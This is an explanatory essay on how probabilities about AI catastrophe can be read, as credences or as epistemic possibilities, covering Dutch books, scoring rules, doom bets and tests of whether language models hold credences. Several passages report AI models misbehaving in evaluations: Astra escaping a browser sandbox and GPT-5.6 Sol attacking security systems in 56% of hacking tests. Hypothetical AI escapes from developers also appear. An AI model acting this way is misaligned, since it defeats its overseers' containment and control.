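# Credence and epistemic possibility: two readings of probability in reasoning about AI

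## What a stated probability about AI can mean

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, often written as a percentage, that someone assigns to a claim whose truth is not yet settled. In discussions of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), such a number has two main readings. The first is that it is a credence, a person's degree of belief in the claim, where 0 means certain it is false and 1 means certain it is true. The second is based on epistemic possibilities, the ways things might be that a given body of knowledge or evidence does not rule out. Each possibility has a weight, and the claim's probability is the share of the total weight that falls on possibilities in which the claim is true. "There is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe" can be read either way, and the choice affects what would show the speaker wrong and what evidence should change the number. People also speak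 of possibilities without weighting them, when they say only that something might happen.

Both kinds of talk reached a large public in 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention after Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had left the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour match what their developers or people at large intend. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes his estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

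A month earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had described the risk from Astra, a model it had not yet released, without giving a number. After several days of internal tests, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's own safety policy. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

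Hubinger's figure reports his own confidence. His statement is true if he is more than 10% confident that AI will kill everyone by 2036, even if humanity is thriving that year. OpenAI's statement of 7 August was about the company's evidence, and it was true if the results to date were compatible with Astra having the capability. After more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold. In one assessment, Astra had escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying machine. If the tests had shown that Astra did not meet the threshold, the August statement would still have been true when OpenAI made it.

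In practice people mix the two. The same post in which Hubinger gave his figure also has him believing that AI "could kill all humans", which is a claim about what is possible. Anthropic explained the extra protections around an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, by writing that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The adverb lets a degree of belief into a statement about possibility, and without saying what degree: a company 99% sure that its model gives no such help and a company 60% sure of it might both choose those words. (Companies also use "cannot rule out" as a trigger for safeguards, which is a separate matter from whether it is true.)

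Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Hubinger's number. He thinks the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, and he calls estimating it useless. The two men plainly disagree, but if each were only reporting how confident he is, both reports could be true and there would be nothing to argue about. So at least one of them must think that a probability has to be judged against something outside the mind of the person who states it.

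### Three concepts of probability

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Alan Hájek distinguishes three main concepts of probability. Evidential probability is how far a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. His example is that the seismological and geological data make a major earthquake in California this decade probable. Degree of confidence is how sure a person is of a claim, as when someone is unsure whether it will rain in Canberra this week but thinks it probably will. Physical probability belongs to systems in the world independently of what anyone thinks, as when a particular radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years.

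The disagreement between Hubinger and Lambert makes most sense as one about evidential probability. Lambert attacks a line of argument behind such forecasts, on which AI takes over more and more of AI research until progress runs out of control. He objects that there is no proof of this and that the argument understates the human bottlenecks in building models and allocating resources. These objections concern the support for the forecast, not Hubinger's sincerity. If Lambert is right, even a sincere credence above 0.1 is too high for the evidence.

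Hájek warns that the three concepts are somewhat entangled. Most philosophers think that evidence and beliefs about physical probabilities should constrain a rational person's confidence. Some hold that one concept is basic and the other two reduce to it, and some hold that at least one of the three is unintelligible.

Psillos and Stergiou (2024), in *Probability and Induction*, use an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher to distinguish probability relative to evidence from physical probability. You know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but you have no information about which. Asked for the probability that it lands heads, you could naturally answer 1/2, since there are two possibilities and no evidence favours either. You could also answer that the probability is 0 or 1 and you do not know which. The answer 1/2 is relative to your evidence, so it rises to 1 if you see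 a head on one side. The physical probability does not change when you look, because it depends on how the coin was made.

Astra in early August was similar to this coin. The model either could or could not already do what the threshold describes, and the only uncertainty was in what OpenAI knew. Extinction within a decade is harder to classify. It depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, so there may be no fact now that settles it. Nobody has a physical theory that gives a chance for it, as the theory of radioactive decay does for radium.

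Where no such theory exists, people usually estimate physical probabilities by counting. An insurer, for example, divides the number of house fires by the number of houses. This method can't be applied directly to human extinction through AI, because the event has never happened, its circumstances have never arisen before, and nobody would survive to record it. One can count similar events instead, but the estimate then depends on which events one chooses. No new technology that alarmed experts has ended humanity so far, but less capable species have fairly often fared badly when they encountered more capable ones. People disagree about whether AI is more like a new technology or a new species, and counting can't settle that. The philosopher Wesley Salmon required any interpretation of probability to provide some method, at least in principle, of finding out what the probabilities are. Hans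 Reichenbach's leading frequency theory clearly fails this requirement for an event with no precedent, and according to Psillos and Stergiou, Salmon thought it failed even as a general account.

Frequencies do exist for smaller questions. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given very hard hacking tasks, would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These are proportions of actual trials, but OpenAI points out that the tests ran without the usual safeguards, and it would take many more steps of reasoning to get from these figures to a probability of catastrophe.

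Much of the public alarm in September came from people hearing a credence as a frequency. "P(doom)" is the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that people who work in a lab may give a p(doom) of 10% just to convey how unsure they are about a technology with no precedent. Outside the lab, people compared it with the risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, where 10% would be a failure rate. That comparison confuses two kinds of probability, but a 10% credence can still be a reason for concern. Few people would board a new type of aircraft whose designer was 10% confident that it would crash, even if the type had never flown and so had no failure rate.

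### The axioms, and four open cases

All three concepts usually share the same arithmetic, which the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. For a finite number of cases, it needs three axioms. No probability is less than 0. The probability that at least one of the possible cases holds is 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.

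The axioms of probability put few limits on which numbers to use. Psillos and Stergiou point out that infinitely many assignments of probability to the faces of a die satisfy them, and only one describes a fair die. The axioms also don't determine what the numbers measure. Hájek notes that lengths, areas and masses obey the same rules when scaled to total 1, and nobody calls those probabilities. Whether a person's credences should obey the axioms is a separate question, which philosophers often approach by asking what bets the person would accept.

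A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Fix some future date, and let "powerful AI" mean AI able to overpower human institutions if it tried. By that date, one of four things will be the case:

- nobody has built powerful AI;
- someone has built it, and its goals are acceptable;
- someone has built it, and its goals conflict with ours, but people stop it;
- someone has built it, its goals conflict with ours, and nobody stops it.

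The cases exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so they form a partition. Suppose a researcher has credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in them, in that order. These add up to 1, as they must. By the addition rule, her credence that someone builds powerful AI is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and her credence that someone builds it with goals that conflict with ours is 0.3.

She can also say how likely the last case is if something else is assumed to be true. This conditional probability is the probability that both claims are true divided by the probability of the assumed one. Given that someone builds powerful AI, her probability that its goals conflict with ours and nobody stops it is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. Given also that its goals conflict with ours, her probability that nobody stops it is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. So she could tell one interviewer 10%, another 17% and a third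 33% without having changed her mind.

The last case is also a different event from human extinction. A powerful AI that nobody stops might leave people alive but permanently without control of their future, and people might use an AI with acceptable goals to build a biological weapon that kills everyone. Lambert complains that people mean very different things by "existential risk", though he grants that Hubinger was clear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly", which can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure because Hubinger's is for extinction.

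Without her numbers, the researcher would be claiming only that the last case is open, meaning that what she knows does not rule it out. This is a much weaker claim, which someone could accept with a credence of 0.001 in that case or with a credence of 0.9. Lambert could accept the same claim about extinction without retracting anything. It is safer to infer possibility from probability than the reverse, because an event with positive probability can happen. Hájek notes that it is more controversial whether everything that can happen must have a positive probability.

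In *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an account that connects numerical probabilities to the bare claim that something might happen. He counts something as epistemically possible for a person when it might be so for all that person knows. It is harder to say whose knowledge should count when a whole company or field is speaking. Chalmers calls a fully specific way things might be a scenario, and he imagines all the scenarios laid out in a space. Every scenario is open to a person who knows nothing, and each thing the person learns excludes some of them. Chalmers adds that theorists usually take a person's credences to be spread over the epistemically possible worlds, that is, the scenarios still open. The researcher's 0.1 is then the total weight on all the open scenarios in which an AI has goals in conflict with ours and nobody stops it, however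 much those scenarios differ otherwise. On this account, a person needs the possibilities before they can have the credences. Where the weights come from, and whether a single number can express ignorance, remain in dispute.

### Three things called a "range of possibilities"

The phrase "a range of possibilities" can mean a list of open cases, a weighting of that list, or an interval of probabilities for one of the cases. The table gives all three for the four-case example. The researcher might offer the intervals if she did not trust her exact figures.

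| Case | On the list of open cases? | Weight | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds powerful AI | Yes | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Someone builds it; acceptable goals | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Conflicting goals; people stop it | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Conflicting goals; nobody stops it | Yes | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

OpenAI's August statement listed two possibilities, that Astra is at the Critical level and that it is not. Evidence can add possibilities to such a list or remove them, but the list does not assign them probabilities, equal or unequal.

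The researcher gives some credence to every case, which in ordinary speech is a wide range of possibilities, but her credence in each is one precise number. With an interval, the credence itself is imprecise. Hájek mentions formal theories that represent a state of opinion by intervals or, more generally, by a whole set of precise probability assignments. The addition rule then carries over to the endpoints, so if the last case has a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, the other three together have a probability between 0.8 and 0.95.

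Several public estimates are stated as intervals. According to Axios, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10%–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. That is a range of probabilities for one outcome, and it gives no information about which other outcomes he thinks possible. Hubinger's ">10%" sets a minimum but no maximum, so it fits a credence of 0.11 or 0.8, although many of those who repeated it dropped the "greater than" sign and discussed a risk of one in ten. Neither man's wording shows whether he is rounding off an exact credence or doesn't have one.

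## Giving a probability as a degree of belief

A credence belongs to a particular person at a particular time, so a woman who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% probability and a man who gives it 1% don't contradict each other. But they would act differently. At a price of 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, she would buy and he would sell, each expecting to profit.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by such trades in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently a few years later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti defined your credence in a claim as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Ramsey observed that in a sense every decision is a bet. For example, a young worker who pays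 into a pension is betting, among other things, that pensions will still exist when she retires.

### The Dutch book

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that a catastrophe will happen and 0.8 that it won't. She would consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and 80 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both for $1.10, she loses 10 cents whatever happens, because exactly one ticket will pay. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.6, she would lose 10 cents by selling both tickets, because she would collect 90 cents and owe $1.

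A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A person is open to one if and only if their credences break the axioms of probability. The "only if" matters because the argument for obeying the axioms would prove little if people who obeyed them were open to a Dutch book too. *Revealed Rationality*, a 2026 paper by the economist Isaiah Andrews, states de Finetti's theorem in this two-way form. Philosophers call credences coherent if no Dutch book can be made against them.

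The two tickets together guarantee a dollar, but she values them at $1.10 when they are offered separately. Her choices therefore depend on how the offer is worded, which Ramsey, commenting on the theorem, thought absurd. His objection holds even if cunning bookmakers are rare and she can always refuse to bet.

The definition in terms of prices is harder to defend than the theorem. You might have different prices for buying and selling the same bet, which some take as a sign of an imprecise credence. A dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so two people with the same credence can set different prices. Making a bet can also affect its outcome. For example, someone who stakes a fortune on sleeping well tonight may lie awake worrying about the money.

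### Accuracy instead of money

The philosopher James Joyce gave another argument, which does not rely on bets, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). He held that the Dutch book argument is too practical to justify a rule about belief. He instead judged a person's credences by how close they come to the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0.

The Brier score squares the gap for each claim and adds the squares, so a lower score is better. If the catastrophe happens, the woman with credences 0.3 and 0.8 is off by 0.7 on one claim and 0.8 on the other, and her score is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. The table compares her with someone whose credences are each 0.05 lower.

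| Credence in catastrophe | Credence in no catastrophe | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The second person is closer to the truth in both outcomes, so the first can know in advance that she could do better. Joyce proved more generally that, for any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out. He credits Roger Rosenkrantz with a similar argument in 1981, based on the Brier score.

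The argument depends on the conditions placed on the measure. If one adds up the plain gaps without squaring them, both people in the table get 1.5 in one outcome and 0.5 in the other, so being coherent brings no advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, most such arguments now assume strictly proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, you expect the lowest penalty if you report exactly the credence you have. The Brier score is strictly proper and the plain gap is not, so someone who sees no reason to prefer strictly proper rules can resist the argument.

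### Changing a credence

A credence also commits its owner to a way of changing her mind. When she becomes certain of some evidence E, and of nothing stronger, her new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E. Bayes' rule gives its value:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The researcher in the four-case example has a credence of 0.1 in the worst case, in which someone builds powerful AI with conflicting goals and nobody stops it. If the worst case is going to happen, she thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that an AI system will escape its developer within five years and stay at large for a month. Otherwise, she thinks the probability is 0.2. Her overall credence in such an escape is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24. If it happens, her credence in the worst case rises to 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

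If the five years pass without an escape, the same rule lowers her credence to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.053. She can't count an escape as evidence of danger without counting its absence as evidence against danger. The two possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average exactly 0.1. So if she is certain that her credence will be 30% next year, she can't coherently keep it at 10% today; it should already be 30%. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen generalized this idea into a principle he called Reflection.

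The new credence depends on the prior credence as well as the evidence. In an example from Psillos and Stergiou, a factory has three machines that make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% are faulty. Given a faulty item, the probability that it came from the first machine is 0.2, and from the third it is 0.6. These two machines have the same fault rate, so the difference comes entirely from how much each makes. In arguments about AI, nobody has comparable figures for setting the prior credence, so two people can agree about what an escape would indicate and still disagree about the danger afterwards.

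### Bets on the end of the world

During the solar eclipse of 11 August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A bet on human extinction is worth nothing to its holder, because it doesn't pay if humanity survives and nobody is left to collect if humanity dies out. Someone 90% sure of extinction should refuse to pay even a cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. She should also be willing to pay nearly a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if humanity survives, because it pays in every future where she can use money. Her prices, 0 and 1, are coherent and pass the Dutch book test, but they don't depend on how likely she thinks extinction is.

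Finance has a name for probabilities read straight off prices: the risk-neutral measure. It shows what a price contains besides belief. Let p be someone's credence in an event, v the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and w its value if it does not. For a small bet, her fair price for a $1 ticket is

p × v / (p × v + (1 − p) × w)

If she gives a house fire a probability of 0.01, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to her after one, the price is 0.03 / 1.02, or nearly 3 cents. This is why people reasonably pay more for insurance than the probability of a claim would suggest. An observer who knows v and w can infer her credence from the price. With extinction, v is 0, so the price is 0 for every credence short of certainty, and the observer can't infer which one she holds. The correction might work for a catastrophe that left people alive and trading, provided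 someone knew what money would be worth afterwards.

The economist Bryan Caplan tried a different solution in a January 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone. The person who expects survival pays first. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then.

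Yudkowsky's reasons for signing the bet affect what we can infer about his credence in the end of the world. If he values a dollar in 2017 and a dollar in 2030 equally, he expects to gain only if that credence is above 0.5. If he discounts future money by 2% a year for ordinary reasons, $100 in 2017 is worth about $129 in 2030 to him, and the threshold falls to 0.35. At 5.5% a year the threshold falls to zero, and he would accept even if he expected no catastrophe. A bank loan at a lower rate would be better for him than the bet whatever his credence, since he wouldn't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. He also had another motive, which he asked Caplan to announce: he was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets in order to save the world.

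Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of his credence. He called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because at that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet. He would have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect whatever the cause.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports a second agreement, with Greg Colburn. Caplan pays Colburn $250 now, and Colburn pays back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. The money doubles in under four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. If Colburn's impatience is 2% a year, he gains only if his credence in extinction by that date is above about 0.46, so his acceptance is better evidence of a high credence than Yudkowsky's was. Caplan adds that people who expect doom ought to be borrowing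 heavily, and that he has never met one who claimed to be. That is a fair challenge to someone with a 90% credence, but a 10% credence in extinction within a decade works out at about 1% a year. This would justify paying only about one percentage point more interest than usual, which is too little for most people to rearrange their finances.

One can also measure credence without money, by imagining a choice. A person can either let history run its course or spin a wheel that brings extinction with probability q and otherwise gives her the same good future she would have had if humanity survived. She should spin when q is low but not when it is high, and the value at which she has no preference is her credence in extinction. This is Ramsey's more careful method of deriving credences from preferences between gambles. It no longer matters that money is worthless after extinction, because both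 options have the same possible outcomes. But since the wheel is imaginary, she risks nothing by answering, and an observer has to take her word for it, as he would if she had stated a percentage.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring requires less of a forecaster than betting does, because she only has to state a probability and wait. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe by some date a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.25. If the date passes without one, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0625. Lower scores are better, so the first person has done much better, but this single outcome doesn't show that the second was wrong.

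One quiet outcome supports a much weaker conclusion. The first forecaster gave it a probability of 0.999 and the second gave it 0.75, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.33. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with equal credence in "0.001 is about right" and "0.25 is about right" should raise their credence in the first from 0.5 to 0.57. Forecasters show their quality over many questions, by having about a quarter of the things they call 25% likely come true.

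Extinction creates a further problem, which waiting longer would not solve. If the catastrophe had happened, the scores would have been 0.998 and 0.5625, and the second forecaster would have won, but nobody would have been alive to calculate them. The Brier score is attractive because you minimize your expected penalty by reporting your true credence, and this fails when only one outcome can be scored. Suppose your credence is 0.1. Over both outcomes, your expected penalty is 0.09 if you report 0.1 and 0.10 if you report 0, so you do better by reporting honestly. If you count only the outcome in which someone survives to keep score, your expected penalty is 0.9 times the square of whatever you report, so the best report is 0. A forecaster who wants a good reputation should therefore say that extinction is impossible, whatever she believes, because she will then have the best possible score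 in any results that people are alive to read.

Forecasts can be scored normally for events that leave people alive to score them, including many that would be steps towards a catastrophe, such as the escape in the researcher's example. A good record on these forecasts is some evidence about a person's judgement, but it doesn't test their forecast of the final step from escape to extinction.

### The complaint that any number will do

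The probability axioms allow a credence in catastrophe of 0.001 or 0.9, and the strictest followers of de Finetti add only Bayes' rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, these rules even allow you to be certain that the sentence you are now reading rules the universe. The example shows that coherent credences can be unreasonable, just as consistent beliefs can be false. A critic of p(doom) can therefore accept everything so far and still call the number arbitrary.

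Some philosophers add the rule that anything possible must have a positive credence. This hardly helps, since it excludes a credence of 0 in the ruling sentence but allows 0.999. Ramsey did not think coherence was enough, and he judged a credence by the habit that produced it. If someone always expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best credence for that habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard works for toadstools, but there is no such proportion for extinction through AI. We can still ask how well a person's way of reaching alarming conclusions has worked on other subjects.

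Objective Bayesians hold that evidence limits credence more strictly. On the most demanding version of their view, a body of evidence permits exactly one credence in each claim, which would be the evidential probability. Jon Williamson's more moderate version requires credences to match the evidence where there is any, and otherwise to stay as even as possible between the basic outcomes. Ramsey doubted that there were any such relations of support between evidence and claims, because he said he could not perceive them and the people who claimed to perceive them disagreed. In the AI case, his doubt has force against anyone who offers a figure as the uniquely correct one, but much less against the modest claim that some figures are unreasonable. Someone who gives 0.9 and can point to nothing in its favour has made a mistake, even if there is no formula for working out what she should have said.

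Another reply is that starting points matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose two people start at 0.001 and 0.25 and receive independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. After two pieces they are at about 0.009 and 0.75, further apart than when they started. After ten they are at 0.983 and 0.99995, and almost agree. Anyone who started at exactly 0 remains at 0. The calculation assumes that both people interpret the evidence in the same way, which is often what people dispute. If an AI system escapes and its developer recaptures it, one observer may see proof that the danger is real while another sees proof that the safeguards work, so their probabilities move further apart. Decisive evidence about extinction might also arrive too late for people to reach agreement.

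Known physical probabilities constrain credence most firmly. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that if you know that an event's chance is x, and have no inside information about how it turns out, your credence in it should be x. If you are unsure of the chance, your credence should be an average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is, so someone evenly divided between 0.02 and 0.2 should have a credence of 0.11. This rule can constrain parts of an argument about AI, for instance where repeated trials show how often a model attempts some forbidden action, but it gives no figure for the whole argument, because nobody knows that chance.

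So the complaint is half right. Coherence alone permits almost any number, and the further constraints narrow the range but don't determine a single number. A speaker who says 10% should give her audience her evidence and reasoning, because without them they learn only how confident she is.

### Whether a language model's 12% is a credence

A language model asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe may answer "12%". In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and they doubt that the usual methods would detect them.

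A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a weighted list. An answer of "12%" is therefore one draw, and a second attempt might give "8%". A researcher can ask the same question a hundred times and look at the spread of answers, but the spread depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so the spread would suggest certainty about everything. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and letting the model draw from every word on the list. Even then, they see no established reason why the spread should match a credence.

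The weights themselves are no easier to interpret as credences, because they attach to words rather than claims. If a researcher asks whether a claim is true and reads off the weight on "Yes", she leaves out the weights on "sure" and "absolutely". She can add those in, but nobody knows how to combine a weight of 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Rewording the question also changes the weights.

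Keeling and Street take a credence to be an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. Ramsey and de Finetti suggest an external test of whether the system acts on the probability it states. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises a philosophical proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before anyone credits a model with a belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the use requirement on medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the model's relevant information, also knowing the decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, so the stated probabilities left something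 out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases. The cases covered kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and most asked for a decision. They used some of the answers to estimate a single number for each case, a supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability did over 90% as well as a number inferred from all the other answers. By de Finetti's standard, that is a good part of having a credence. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models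 believe anything.

Coherence is less reliable. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session, and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning against each model's answers. In one bad case, the answers were 0.4000 that the stock would fall by no more than a certain amount, 0.3833 that it would rise by less than that amount, and 0.8167 that one or the other would happen. The third probability should have equaled the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. Across the models, the guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% to about 20% of the money staked. In the most coherent model, mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the answers less coherent. Asking that model all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence.

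*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue but often incoherent across several. It also found that models do not follow Bayes' rule accurately when they answer without first writing out their reasoning.

This makes it uncertain whose credence the 12% would be. Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. If those numbers are credences, they belong only partly to the model and partly to the conversation, and the next user may get a different one. None of these experiments asked about extinction, where a model could also be repeating the many human estimates it has been trained on. A user can at least make the easiest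 check, which is to ask for the probability of catastrophe in one session and of no catastrophe in another. If the answers are 12% and 95%, a pair of tickets that pay $1 on each outcome would cost $1.07 at those odds, although only one of them can pay.

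## Saying that an outcome is possible for all we know

An outcome is epistemically possible for someone if nothing she knows rules it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* compares the idea to a detective's list of suspects. With little evidence, almost anyone might have done it. Then the detective learns that the butler was in the gazebo at the time and crosses him off. If only one name is left, that person must be guilty. The facts of the crime stay the same while the detective's knowledge changes. A second detective with less evidence can have a longer list without either of them having made a mistake.

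### What "superintelligence is possible" can mean

"Apollo 11 might have crashed on the Moon" can mean that the landing could have gone wrong, which is true, or that for all we know it did go wrong, which is false. Chalmers distinguishes the ways things might have been from the ways things might be in the actual world. Epistemic possibility concerns only the second.

What is possible for all we know also differs from what the laws of nature allow. Physics allows a second Great Pyramid to stand in central London by 2030, but we know that it won't. Something can also be possible for all we know when it is in fact impossible. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample can truly say that it might be true and might be false, although one of the two is mathematically impossible.

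Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. "Superintelligence is possible" can mean that physics permits such a machine, that people could build one with the money and technology they will have, or that for all we know someone will build one by 2036. A common argument is that the brain is a physical object and evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of intelligence. This is good support for the claim about physics, but it doesn't show that anyone might build such a machine by 2036, because the argument would hold even if we knew that the necessary chips or electricity would not exist by then.

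Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of ruling out superintelligence because nobody has shown it to be possible. The lack of proof may be a fair objection about the physics or the engineering, but if we don't know whether such a machine can exist, then for all we know it can.

Epistemic possibility is therefore easy to establish, and some philosophers want a stricter notion. *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* proposes that, outside logic, the possible is what our evidence positively allows. By that standard, someone who calls superintelligence possible has to produce evidence for it and can't rely on the other side's lack of a refutation.

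### Whose knowledge counts

Under the simplest rule, whether an outcome is possible for all we know depends only on what the speaker knows. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie says that Laura might be in the living room. Julia replies that Laura can't be there, because she left for Hungary that morning, and Katie admits that she was wrong. Under the simple rule, Katie's statement was true, since she didn't know that Laura had left. Her admission makes sense if Julia's knowledge counted too. Sometimes the knowledge of people outside the conversation also counts. For example, a person asked whether the universe might expand forever can sensibly answer that only a scientist would know.

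In *Possibility* (1967), Ian Hacking argued that even this is too narrow. He described the mate of a salvage ship who misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. The log shows that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Nobody knew this when the mate spoke, but Hacking thought the mate's statement was false. He proposed that something is possible only if nobody knows that it isn't so and no practicable investigation would show that it isn't. The holder of a ticket in a fair lottery might win, because no inquiry before the draw could prove otherwise. If the lottery was rigged, some feasible espionage would have shown that he could not win.

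Paul Teller objected that an expectant father can truly say that his child might be a boy and might be a girl, even though a medical test would settle the question. Teller suggested pooling what the members of a group know and asking whether someone who knew all of it could rule the outcome out. Kochiras (2006), in *Belief Contexts and Epistemic Possibility*, thinks that the salvage ship example needs no new rule. In her view, it was physically impossible for the wreck to be in the bay, and Hacking mistook this for an epistemic impossibility. This reasonably defends the mate, but it doesn't explain why he would probably take his words back, as Katie did.

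Keith DeRose proposed a more flexible rule in 1991. In his example, John has symptoms of cancer, and his doctor runs a test that can rule cancer out but can't confirm it. The test rules it out, but the doctor hasn't yet told the family. When John's brother asks John's wife, Jane, whether John has cancer, she says that it's possible. The doctor tells a colleague that it's impossible. Both seem to be right. But if the brother asks Jane whether it is *possible* that John has cancer, she may answer that she doesn't know and that only the doctors do. DeRose concludes that the context determines both whose knowledge counts and which ways of finding out are relevant.

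An AI laboratory with unpublished test results can be in the doctor's position. Suppose it tests whether a new model can design a dangerous virus, and the results rule this out. An outside researcher, who knows about the test but not the results, tells a journalist that the model might be able to do it.

| Whose knowledge counts | Is the researcher's statement true? |
|---|---|
| Hers alone | Yes |
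| Hers and the journalist's | Yes, unless the journalist has seen the results |
| That of everyone who studies the model, including the laboratory | No |
| Hers, plus whatever she could practicably find out | No if the laboratory would tell her, yes if it would refuse |
| That of whoever is judging the statement | True for her, false for the laboratory's staff |

The last row is the relativist view, on which the same statement can be true for one judge and false for another.

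If the laboratory's chief executive has not opened the report, he can truthfully say that he can't rule the ability out. If he says "we", listeners will take him to be speaking for the staff too, and they have ruled it out. If the tests had instead shown beyond doubt that the model has the ability, a press release saying that it "might" would be true on every row of the table, because nobody can know that a true claim is false. It would still mislead readers, who would assume that the laboratory was unsure.

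Knowledge can also be spread across an organisation. One team may know that designing the virus requires a certain step, while another knows that the model always fails at that step. Neither team has ruled out the ability, but on Teller's definition it is not epistemically possible for the laboratory as a whole. The decisive evidence may even be in transcripts that nobody has read. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case, a hard drive holding more data than anyone could know, to argue that possibility sometimes depends on the available evidence rather than on what anyone knows.

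Hacking's rule, taken literally, would have made OpenAI's August statement about Astra false if the later tests had cleared the model. This counts against the rule, as does the case of the expectant father.

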